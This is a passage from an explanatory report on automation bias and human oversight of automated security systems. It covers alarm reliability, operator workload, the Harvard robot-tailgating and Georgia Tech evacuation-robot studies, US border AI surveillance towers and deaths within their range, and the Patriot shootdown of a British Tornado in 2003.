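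The 65% test is harder still to apply to security alarms, because the result depends on whether correct silences count. These studies count an aid as right when it correctly stays silent. Conflict Probe passed the test when the analysts gave it credit for every correct silence, and failed when they gave it none. If each minute in each zone of the 100-zone perimeter is one decision, there are 52.6 million decisions a year. The sensors are wrong in about 36,500 of them, so they are right 99.93% of the time. Disconnected sensors would score even better, because they would be wrong only once, when the intruder came. If only alarms count, the working sensors are right about 0.003% of the time.

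A more natural measure for an alarm station is the share of alarms that are real. Rein and colleagues looked for a minimum acceptable share, but the studies they had did not show a reliable relationship between that share and performance. Their research therefore does not support a claim that, for example, one real alarm in 100 is enough.

The experiments also gave people all the information that the aid had. Someone with a faulty warning light can still read the gauges. An operator responsible for several kilometres of dark fence usually can't tell where to look without a sensor, so even one that is mostly wrong may be much better than nothing. The 70% figure fits video software better, at least where one person could watch all the cameras.

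People may keep depending on an aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better without it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*. Yet *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found people making far too little use of a good aid, one with a d′ of 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time when targets are as common as non-targets. Although the aid also displayed its level of certainty, the human and the aid together performed poorly, and pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

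### False alarms and misses teach different lessons

The operator of an alarm system has to decide whether to act when it sounds and whether to check anyway when it is quiet. False alarms mostly make operators less likely to act, because they learn that an alarm probably means nothing. Misses make them more likely to check when the system is quiet, because they learn that it can fail to detect a threat.

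Operators see nuisance alarms far more often than misses. When a rabbit sets off an alarm, the operator finds out within seconds, but nobody learns of a miss unless someone later discovers a hole in the fence or a missing laptop. A site with one intrusion a year might go twenty years before a sensor that detects 95% of intruders misses one, and a broken sensor in a zone that nobody crosses looks the same as a working one. Operators therefore tend to distrust alarms more than the absence of alarms, and they may buy or tune equipment accordingly.

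A high rate of nuisance alarms and a good detection record make the same operator trust the system both too little and too much. An operator who has seen 5,000 rabbits dismisses the next alarm too quickly, which is a form of disuse. The same operator no longer glances at the quiet cameras because they have never known the system to miss an intruder, which is complacency.

Some invented figures show how these habits combine. Suppose a careful operator correctly identifies 80% of real alarms and also spots 30% of the intruders whom the sensor missed, by watching the other cameras. Nuisance alarms cut the 80% to 50%, and complacency cuts the 30% to zero. The table gives the share of intruders the site notices:

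| Sensor detects | Careful operator | Dismisses alarms too quickly | Ignores quiet cameras | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78% | 49% | 76% | 48% |
| 50% | 55% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 0% (failed, and nobody knows) | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Complacency does almost no harm while the sensor works well, so a manager who measured performance then would see little wrong. The harm comes when the sensor fails, for example on a freezing night, and the operator is the only protection left.

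Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance. They compared failures in which the aid gave wrong advice, which test for automation bias, with failures in which it gave no advice when it should have, which test for complacency. In security, the two call for different precautions. Showing the operator the original picture next to the software's label helps against a wrong label, but when the software produces no label, the operator has none to check.

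Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not remove it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which training and instructions did not prevent. Doctors are also prone to this bias, and in an evaluation of a computer diagnosis system, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

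At most guard posts, the person watching the screens also answers the telephone, issues visitor badges and writes the log. Writing the log when the screens are quiet is a sensible use of time, and it becomes a mistake only because the operator cannot know how often the system misses something.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, a survey of 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Japan. Respondents had to identify aircraft with help from a decision aid. The experimenters varied whether the aid was a human or an AI and whether they described it as highly competent.

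People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a shallow grasp of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the aid was described.

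The paper argues that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior military staff who identify aircraft, because the task needs no special background. That is plausible for a first encounter with an AI aid. It is less convincing for staff who have used the same aid for 500 shifts and seen it fail, an experience that a single survey could not give its respondents. The results also do not explain accidents such as those involving Patriot missile crews in 2003 (covered in a later section), where the operators were trained and followed established practice.

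If the pattern holds for security buyers, a manager who has seen one sales demonstration may be more at risk than one who has seen none. The effect of the description also matters, because vendors write it. A guard told on the first day that the cameras find 99% of weapons may well rely on them more than one told that they cover a quarter of the building.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes research on current AI systems at work as still limited. The 42 camera operators whom See discusses were tested in or before 2011, before neural networks were commonly used to sort the pictures. How guards respond after a year of AI video alerts remains an open question. The answer may vary even within one system, since Omnilert's reviewer and local officials in the Baltimore County case reached opposite conclusions about the same picture.

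### Following a robot and letting one in

People can trust a machine that moves and speaks even if they have never used it. In a Georgia Tech experiment, volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

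All 26 people in the main test followed it, although half of them had just watched it perform badly, according to Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. By the formula used earlier for sensors, 26 out of 26 supports a rate of at least 89% at 95% confidence, and the 13 who had seen the robot fail support a rate of at least 79%. The full project had 42 volunteers, and in further trials the researchers told several people that the robot had broken down. Participants questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*

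Most of the volunteers were college students, and the fire was not real. The researchers suggested that participants might have sensed they were safe, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This contrast is a reason for caution about laboratory evidence in general. A guard who says in training that they would question the robot might not do so with smoke in the corridor.

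In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two student residences at Harvard University. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors warned residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves getting in that way. The experiment involved 108 people in 72 trials. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for a fictional company called Robot Grub.

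| What the robot did | Who met it | Let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave the building | People alone | 4 of 10 |
| Asked to enter, no disguise | People alone | 3 of 16 |
| Asked to enter, no disguise | Groups | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter with cookies | People alone | 16 of 21 |
| Asked to enter with cookies | Groups | 8 of 10 |

The disguise made the largest difference to people on their own, raising the share who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. Groups were willing to admit the robot even without the disguise. One group let it in after someone asked whether it had a swipe card and got no answer. People mentioned that there might be a bomb in 15 trials, and still helped the robot in 13 of them. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents of a building with guards and staff may have assumed someone else would deal with it.

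The experiment used one unfamiliar robot in two buildings, and most participants were students. One woman said she helped it in only so that she could share the video. The numbers in each row are small, so the gap between entering and leaving could be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that people trust robots more than they trust each other. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The plain robot succeeded much less often with people on their own.

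Still, both experiments suggest that people are influenced by whether a robot looks official. Some of the Georgia Tech volunteers said the lit sign made the robot seem legitimate, and the cookies had the same effect at Harvard. Staff at a site with its own patrol or delivery robots get used to seeing robots in the corridor, so the site needs doors that can check a robot's authorisation, as they would a person's, instead of relying on staff to judge whether it looks as if it belongs.

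### How much one person can supervise

CCTV operators typically watch between 3 and 30 scenes at once, according to See. An operator who looks at each of 30 scenes for two seconds sees each one once a minute. If an intruder crosses a scene in ten seconds, the chance that the operator looks at it while the intruder is there is (10 + 2) / 60, or 20%. The chance is 60% with ten scenes and 100% with three. The real figures may be better because movement at the edge of vision can draw the eye, but an operator can also look at the right scene and not notice the intruder.

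Experiments on watching several displays have produced mixed results on whether performance declines over time. In one described by the National Academies, observers monitored three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. Training may help, since people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic did not decline during the session. Such training suits a signal that always looks the same, such as a light on a panel, better than an intruder, whose appearance is unpredictable.

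Software that raises alerts removes the need to keep looking at every screen, and the limit then becomes the number of alerts. Suppose each one takes a minute on average to check and record. If alerts arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average delay before the operator can start on a new one:

average wait = busy share / (1 − busy share) × average checking time

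| Alerts per hour | Share of the hour the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes |

At 50 alerts an hour, the operator still has ten minutes free in each hour, and the post would look adequately staffed on a time sheet. But alerts would wait five minutes on average, long enough for a five-minute break-in to end before anyone looked at it. At 60 or more alerts an hour, the queue never clears. The noisiest stretch of fence in Vermont raised 405 alarms in a day, or about 17 an hour, so three such stretches in one storm would be enough to cause a five-minute wait. An operator in that position will start dismissing alerts unread, whatever they think of the system.

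The same calculation applies to patrol robots, which need attention when they are stuck or blocked as well as when they detect someone. If each robot needs a minute of help five times an hour, one person supervising ten of them faces 50 requests an hour. With four robots, the supervisor would face 20 requests an hour, with a wait of about 30 seconds. Buyers should run a trial and measure the actual number of requests at the busiest hour, because an average over the whole night hides the periods when the queue builds up.

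## From alert to response: the record of US border towers

When an operator opens an alert and sees a person on the screen, they still have to send an agent. Along the US border with Mexico, the nearest free agent may be an hour away on dirt tracks, and the person keeps walking in the meantime. Almost three decades of spending, audits and disputes over the towers there have produced a long public record of what happens after a machine detects someone.

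### When an alert comes too late

Security engineers call a detection timely if the intruder still needs more time to finish than the responders need to arrive:

time remaining > time to check the alert + time to dispatch + travel time

In the Sandia example earlier, locked doors caused most of the saboteur's delay. In open desert, the only delay is the time a person still needs to walk to a point where agents would lose the chance to find them, such as a road where a car is waiting.

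Suppose that road is 12 kilometres north of the border and the walker covers 4 kilometres an hour. Checking the alert takes 5 minutes, finding and briefing an agent takes 15, and the agent needs an hour to get there. In those 80 minutes, the walker covers about 5.3 kilometres. A tower therefore has to detect the walker in the first 6.7 kilometres, because even a perfect detection after that would come too late for the agent to arrive in time.

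| Distance walked when the tower detects the person | Time left | Agent free at once (80 minutes) | Agent free after two hours (200 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 165 minutes | In time | Too late |
| 6 km | 90 minutes | In time, by 10 minutes | Too late |
| 9 km | 45 minutes | Too late | Too late |

When the only agent is busy for two hours, even an alert at the border line comes too late, because the whole walk takes only three hours. The terrain matters as much. Where the nearest houses are 500 metres from the line, the walker can reach them in less than eight minutes, so a tower helps only if an agent is already close by.

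The agent also has to find someone who has moved since the alert, which is much easier if the tower tracks them continuously. If the tower loses track of a person for 15 minutes, they could be anywhere within a kilometre, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 50 square kilometres.

### From ISIS to autonomous towers

The first federal attempt at a "virtual wall" was the Integrated Surveillance and Intelligence System (ISIS), which began in 1997. It cost nearly $500 million before the government merged it into a successor, the America's Shield Initiative, in 2004, according to Reason's *Homeland Security Is Spending $1 Billion on 'Autonomous' Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). The next program, SBInet (Secure Border Initiative Network), was supposed to combine cameras, radar and ground sensors into a single picture of the border.

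In January 2011 the Secretary of Homeland Security ended SBInet as originally conceived because it did not meet standards for cost-effectiveness and viability. *Border Security*, a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, says the decision drew on US Army field tests and an independent comparison of alternatives. The department told CBP, its border agency, to buy existing, proven equipment suited to each region's terrain instead.

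Reported costs for SBInet differ widely. Reason puts the cost at $3 billion. At a 2014 House hearing, a member said hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent to put 53 of the border's nearly 2,000 miles under surveillance. The larger figure may include fences and other work under the wider Secure Border Initiative, so it is safer not to use it for the towers alone.

CBP's replacement plan covered Arizona and had an estimated cost of $1.5 billion over ten years, a figure GAO doubted, according to Defense Daily's *CBP's New Arizona Border Technology Plan at Risk, GAO Warns*. The largest item was a set of Integrated Fixed Towers, tall masts with radar and cameras that an operator controls from a distant station. By 2018 there were 23, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

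The defence company Anduril won a contract for autonomous towers in 2020. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) merged that programme with the fixed towers and two older networks of camera masts, one for each land border, to form the Integrated Surveillance Towers programme.

Dave Maass of EFF, which opposes the towers, told Reason that the strategy has not changed since the 1990s and has failed throughout. He said CBP launches a programme under a new name and auditors find it wasteful a few years later. The first two programmes fit his description reasonably well. His description is less fair to the current one, because its towers sort their own pictures, a job the earlier systems left to people, though they may not do it well enough.

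### How a tower hands over to an agent

On a fixed tower, the radar detects movement and an operator turns the camera to look. An autonomous tower turns its own camera to the spot, and software classifies the object in the image as a person, a vehicle or an animal. The system alerts an agent only if the object is of interest, and keeps tracking it while the agent decides whether to send anyone.

This ought to ease agents' workload. With the older towers, a single agent may watch dozens of cameras while also handling radios and ground sensors, according to Uno TV's *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza*, a Spanish-language account of a 2026 investigation into the towers. Research on screen monitoring suggests that nobody can do that well for a whole shift.

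But mistakes are harder to notice when the tower is autonomous. An operator on an older tower who cannot tell whether a shape on the screen is a cow can zoom in or ask a colleague. If an autonomous tower labels a group of people as cattle, it sends no alert, so the agent has no reason to look. Current and former agents told the investigators that this had happened, and that the software had also failed to raise alerts for rafts covered with tarpaulins. Several estimated that in the early years the towers missed 10% to 15% of the events they should have recorded.

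That estimate is a recollection, not a test result, and agents can only count the misses they later learned about, as they might from footprints or a second sensor. The true figure for those years could easily be higher. The current figure could be lower, since developers have had time to correct the software.

Agents also described losing track of people when a large group split up or walked from one tower's area into another's. CBP officials told GAO that some autonomous towers use Anduril's Lattice software to combine data from separate systems. They hoped it would serve as a stopgap until the department decides on a single display for all its sensors.

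### Broken cameras and missing measures

In October 2024 NBC News reported on an internal Border Patrol memo about the Remote Video Surveillance System, the older network of camera masts. About 150 of its towers, or 30%, were out of order. According to EFF, the memo attributed the outages to "several technical problems". These figures don't include the newer autonomous towers, which belong to a different network.

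CBP officials told GAO that the camera masts and fixed towers had been available more of the time since February 2025, because spare parts were easier to get and CBP had installed new radars, cameras and power equipment. Ageing hardware and a shortage of parts therefore probably caused much of the earlier downtime. GAO gives no percentage for the improvement.

A shortage of parts can disable several towers in a district at once, so a neighbouring tower may not be available as a backup. The Border Patrol union complained that the broken towers endangered agents, according to Reason (2024). Agents who expect a camera to warn them are worse off when it fails than agents who never had a camera.

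No one knows how much security the border lost during the outages, because CBP had never adopted a way to measure what the towers contribute. GAO had advised it to do so, and members of a House subcommittee were angry at a 2014 hearing that it had not.

According to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), the tower programme has three key performance parameters, the formal requirements that the equipment has to meet: detection, availability and data transmission. The existing towers have met all three, and testing for future ones has not begun. None of the parameters covers whether an agent looked at an alert, left in time or found anybody, so a tower could meet all three while its alerts went unanswered. The availability result also appears to conflict with the 2024 memo, though a system can meet a requirement when tested and later decline for lack of parts.

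The programme has also run since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that fixes its expected cost, schedule and performance. Officials blamed fluctuating funds and instructions to buy particular towers. They expected approval by January 2026 and proposed dropping the analysis of whether the programme is affordable. In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its large purchases, but by May 2026 it had re-established at least one part of that office.

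The northern border has a similar gap. In 2019 GAO found that CBP had no measures of how well it secured the border with Canada between official crossings, and recommended that the Border Patrol and CBP's air and marine branch each develop some. CBP agreed, and by 2026 it had taken some steps but had not finished, according to *Northern Border Security*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (MacLeod, 2026).

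### What the RAND study found

One study, funded by DHS, did try to measure the towers' effect. In *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, Treyger, Robbins and colleagues (2020), working at a centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department, examined whether surveillance technology changed the number of people the Border Patrol apprehended between official crossings on the southwest border. Because the technology had not been assigned at random, they used quasi-experimental methods to try to separate its effect from coincidence.

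Their most robust finding was that deploying Integrated Fixed Towers was associated with fewer apprehensions in the zones where they stood. They stressed that this result was ambiguous, and they presented the work partly to show that such methods could be useful.

Readers have taken the finding in different ways. EFF edited an article in December 2024 to make clear that RAND had found a negative effect on apprehensions. "Negative" here means that the number went down. It does not mean that the towers made security worse, nor does it show that they made it better, because the number of apprehensions is the product of two things:

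apprehensions = people crossing × share of them caught

In a hypothetical zone, 1,000 people cross in a year and agents catch 500 of them. After towers are installed, apprehensions fall to 420. If the towers deterred people, perhaps 600 crossed and agents caught 70% of them. If the towers distracted agents or gave them poor information, perhaps 1,000 still crossed and agents caught 42%. The towers succeeded in the first case and failed in the second, but the number of apprehensions is the same in both.

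A working tower can lower the number of apprehensions, as one operator's account in the Los Angeles Times shows. When he turned a camera towards a group hiding behind a tree, a smugglers' lookout with binoculars on the Mexican side saw it move and directed the group back across the border by mobile phone. The Border Patrol counts that as a win, although it apprehended no one. It is unclear whether the win lasted, since nothing stopped the group from trying again elsewhere.

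According to a response in HSToday, a homeland security publication, effective technology first produces a spike in apprehensions, after which smugglers change tactics and move to another area, so a later fall cannot be credited to one technology. The response adds that terrain affects comparisons between kinds of tower. These objections are sound, but they apply equally to anyone who cites rising apprehensions as proof that towers work. If crossers only moved, the zone looks safer but the border as a whole has not changed, and the new route may be more dangerous.

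The RAND result does not show that the towers work or that they are useless. Better evidence would need an estimate of how many people crossed unseen, with and without towers, over an area large enough to include the places crossers moved to.

### Deaths within range of the towers

Officials have long promoted the towers partly as a way to help migrants in distress, according to Marketplace's *Flaws in AI-powered surveillance tech are costing lives at the southern border* (2026). MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego therefore investigated how many people had died close to the towers, and published their findings in September 2026.

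O'Donnell and Guo (2026) report in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* that José Morales Bernal, 31, crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024. He was within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. Workers at a nearby landfill saw him that morning, and hours later they found him lying motionless on the sand and called the Border Patrol. Agents arrived 45 minutes later, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Torres de vigilancia con IA en la frontera de EE.UU* (2026). He was already dead, 360 feet (about 110 metres) from the closest tower. An autopsy found that he died of environmental exposure. Another 18 people died within range of the same three towers that year.

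In a 15-month investigation, the reporters interviewed more than 45 people, including Border Patrol agents, medical examiners, sheriffs and former officials. They located deaths by combining records from two humanitarian groups, No More Deaths and Humane Borders, with new ones from more than a dozen agencies. Texas publishes no such data, so they sent requests to sheriffs in 17 counties and got usable files from 14, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers, which EFF had mapped from public records, satellite images and road trips.

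Their main results, for 2015 to early 2026, were these:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deaths within a tower's advertised range | More than 1,050, about a quarter of those analysed |
| Towers with at least one death in range | Nearly two thirds |
| Deaths in range of Anduril's autonomous towers since 2021 | More than 110 |

The towers' advertised range doesn't account for hills, so the reporters also modelled the terrain. Some towers had a clear view of only 10% of the area they supposedly covered, but most of the deaths occurred outside these blind spots.

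Some individual cases are harder to dismiss than the totals. A 24-year-old woman died near an Anduril tower that should have had a clear view of the spot, according to the terrain model. Her body lay there for weeks until agents on patrol found it. In another case, a man and his 30-year-old brother had walked more than a kilometre within range of two AI towers when the brother began to struggle for breath. The man dragged him into the shade, but agents came only after the man waved at a helicopter, and by then his brother had died.

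The reporters could not establish in each case whether the towers failed to detect the person or detected them and nobody came in time. There is evidence that both happen. Towers have missed groups and rafts, and agents said they were too few to answer every alert. Agents also sometimes held back on purpose, for example to see which route a group would take. The reporters documented a camera operator who watched migrants fall into a river, and volunteers who passed on the coordinates of lost people whom searchers later found dead.

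Waiting to observe a group may be reasonable when the aim is an arrest, because agents have some time to spare if a walker still has two hours to go. When someone has heatstroke, help has to arrive while they are still alive, and nobody in the control room knows how long they can survive. Radar detects people by their movement, so a person who collapses may drop off the screen just as they begin to need help. This is an inference from how the sensor works, and no source confirms that it happened to any of the dead.

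### What a death near a tower can prove

The death count cannot show that the towers caused the 1,050 deaths or failed to prevent them. Agencies tend to put towers where people cross, and more people die where more people cross. If 10,000 people crossed an area with towers and 20 died, while 2,000 crossed an area without them and 10 died, the area with towers would have twice as many deaths but less than half the risk per person. Nobody can make this comparison with real data because there are no reliable figures for crossings.

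The dates are also uncertain, because searchers may find remains long after a death and the reporters had to estimate when CBP installed each tower. Some people may have died before the nearest tower was running, or on a day when it was out of order. Other errors lower the total, since the reporters had locations for only about 600 of roughly 800 towers and some people's remains are never found. They regard their total as an undercount, according to Newsroom America.

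A cluster of deaths doesn't give a detection probability either. Suppose each of the three towers around Morales missed 15% of people, the top of the agents' estimate, and the misses were independent. All three would miss the same person about 0.3% of the time (0.15³), or about 17 in 5,000 crossers. People whom no tower detected are probably more likely to die there, so this low rate doesn't rule out missed detections among the deaths. The three towers also came from the same maker, so their misses are unlikely to be independent, which would raise the number of people missed by all three.

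A fair account of the towers would also need the number of rescues they started, which no source gives. The Border Patrol recorded more than 5,800 rescues and 704 migrant deaths in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Uno TV, and some of those rescues may have begun with a tower alert. It is plausible that surveillance helps agents know where people in trouble are, as John Mennell, an Arizona Border Patrol spokesman, said in Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*.

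CBP could settle much of this by comparing the deaths with its own logs, which in principle record when it installed each tower and when the tower was working. Sources told the reporters that it has never done so. Footage from the Anduril towers could show whether a person appeared on camera, but the system deletes it after 30 days unless there is an open investigation. Remains may lie undiscovered for weeks or months, so the footage can be gone before anyone knows about the death.

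Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. It added that actual coverage depends on terrain, obstacles and the privacy limits CBP sets for each tower. The point about missed detections is logically correct, but it does not help the woman's family or anyone else find out which of the two explanations is true. The company referred questions about particular incidents to CBP.

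Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said the towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. She said the agency judges the technology by detection, coordination of the response, agents' safety and mission outcomes, according to Newsroom America. CBP did not address the deaths or the specific cases. Its criteria are broader than the three parameters in GAO's assessment, and they are hard to reconcile with the reporters' finding that DHS tracks neither these deaths nor other measures of the towers' success or failure.

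Officials who had overseen border security in the last four presidential administrations told the reporters they believed deaths near the virtual wall were rare or never happened, but none could point to a government analysis. The over-reliance in this case came mostly from senior officials, who assumed that the area within a tower's range was being watched, rather than from operators trusting a screen. The agency collected no data that could have corrected that assumption.

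### How many towers there are, and how many are coming

GAO's 2026 assessment puts the number of existing towers at 803 on one page and 830 on the next, without explaining the difference. The lower figure fits the plan, since officials described 1,497 new towers on top of 803, for the total of 2,300 that CBP wants by March 2034. The higher figure, which EFF and Reason both use, may be 803 with two digits swapped or a count from a different date. With either figure, the plan would nearly triple the network.

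The plan has grown quickly from an earlier target of a notional 350 towers, according to GAO. Officials said the new towers would be long-range autonomous ones for coasts and waterways, and Congress now requires all new towers to have autonomous capabilities. A CBP procurement notice (2026) announces one order for about 542 new towers and the re-equipping of about 348 old ones. About 350 AI towers already operate, according to Infobae's *El muro de Trump va más allá del acero* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

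The roughly $1 billion that officials expect from the 2025 spending law may not be enough to cover both new towers and upgrades. In 2024 DHS approved up to 42 autonomous towers with $34 million of funding, or about $810,000 each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding upgrades to CBP's old ones. A bulk order may lower the price, but long-range towers may cost more. Infobae puts the cost of the expansion at more than $1.5 billion.

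The outages of 2024 have made upkeep a greater worry. Officials told GAO that they have the money to deploy towers through the 2028 fiscal year but need more than planned to operate and maintain them. In 2023 the government put the lifetime cost of its tower plans at $6.2 billion, according to Uno TV. If it funds the towers but not the spare parts, it can expect more broken cameras, this time across a network almost three times the size.

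More towers near towns also bring more alerts about people who live there. According to Infobae, the AI towers already watch more than a million people in the two countries, and the areas they cover include homes, schools and playgrounds. Even software that recognised people perfectly could not distinguish a resident walking a dog from someone who has just crossed the border, so more accurate detection does not reduce these nuisance alarms. CBP's privacy limits do reduce them, but they also reduce coverage.

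The number of agents available also limits the response to alerts. On the northern border, the Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years, according to MacLeod, while the number of agents fell from 2,073 to 1,948. The staffing rate for the specialists who monitor the technology also fell. Officials blamed a lack of money for transfers and high housing prices, so the decline does not show that towers replaced agents. Staffing was better on the southwest border, where 90% of authorised agent positions were filled, compared with 78% in the north.

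Suppose a station's patrols can answer 30 alerts a day and its towers produce 25, so every alert gets a response. If the number of towers triples and alerts rise in proportion, the patrols can answer only 40% of the 75 daily alerts unless the station also gets more agents. The 2025 law pays for 3,000 more Border Patrol agents, which will help if CBP can recruit and keep them, but many of the agents it hired between 2007 and 2009 can start retiring in 2027.

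According to Newsroom America, Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois has announced a bill to end the tower programme, citing the deaths, but the bill is unlikely to pass. Both her claim that the towers "just don't work" and CBP's claim that they are essential go further than the evidence, but CBP is much better placed to test its claim.

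## Automated weapons and mistaken targets

When an automated weapon's software misidentifies a target, someone may die, and the crew may have only seconds to prevent it. Such weapons have existed for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists several that can select and attack targets without a human under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun on warships, the US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot missiles. Failures in air defence are the best documented publicly, because governments have investigated the accidents and published at least some of their findings.

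### How long an operator has

A missile 30 kilometres away that closes at 1,000 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds, but the operator gets much less time than that. Suppose the radar and software need 8 seconds to establish a track and classify it. The interceptor also averages 1,000 metres a second, and it has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the site. The missile covers its last 5 kilometres in 5 seconds, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly out that far, which leaves

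30 − 5 − 5 − 8 = 12 seconds

for a person to read the display, question anything odd and decide. The same assumptions give very different answers for other targets:

| Target | Time until it arrives | Time left for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 30 km, 1,000 m/s | 30 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Missile at 100 km, 1,000 m/s | 100 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Jet at 30 km, 250 m/s | 120 seconds | 87 seconds |

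A crew would have time to radio headquarters about the jet, but not about the nearer missile. But the crew has only the software's label to go by in judging how long it has. If the software labels a friendly jet as a missile, the crew will believe it has to hurry and will have less time to discover the mistake.

### Who decides to fire

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system tracks and recommends targets, but an operator has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody could intervene. These definitions follow *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

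The choice of mode matters most when the operator is unsure. Suppose the software wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft as hostile. By the time the crew has to act, it has recognised 25 of them as friendly, has wrongly agreed that 15 are hostile, and is still unsure about 60. These figures are invented, but they show how the modes differ:

| Arrangement | Friendly aircraft fired on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
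| Operator must approve, and holds fire when unsure | 15 |
| Operator must approve, and fires when unsure | 75 |
| Operator may veto, and does so only when sure | 75 |
| Fully automatic | 100 |

Requiring the crew's approval before the system fires protects friendly aircraft only if the crew holds fire when in doubt. If the army teaches its crews to trust the system, requiring approval works no better than giving them a veto. A veto also becomes less useful as crews have less time to decide. If a crew could recognise only five of 100 aircraft in the time available, it would let the system fire on the other 95.

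US military policy requires "positive human control" over automated weapons. According to Hawley, nobody has ever clearly defined the phrase, and developers and users will claim to meet the requirement even if they do little more than put someone at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries protected coalition forces from ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no general assignment to shoot down aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

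At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on its screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide, and it fired. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator. Several protections had failed, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004):

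| Protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Software classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending jet matched them |
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the jet's had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted IFF | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
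| View of the wider airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| The crew's judgement | The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |

These failures were connected. The British inquiry thought that poor communications might also have made it harder for the battery to get the unencrypted codes, so one missing piece of equipment may have weakened two protections. Pilots had procedures to follow if their IFF failed, but these were useless to a crew that didn't know about the fault.

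The newly trained crew was also monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

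### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

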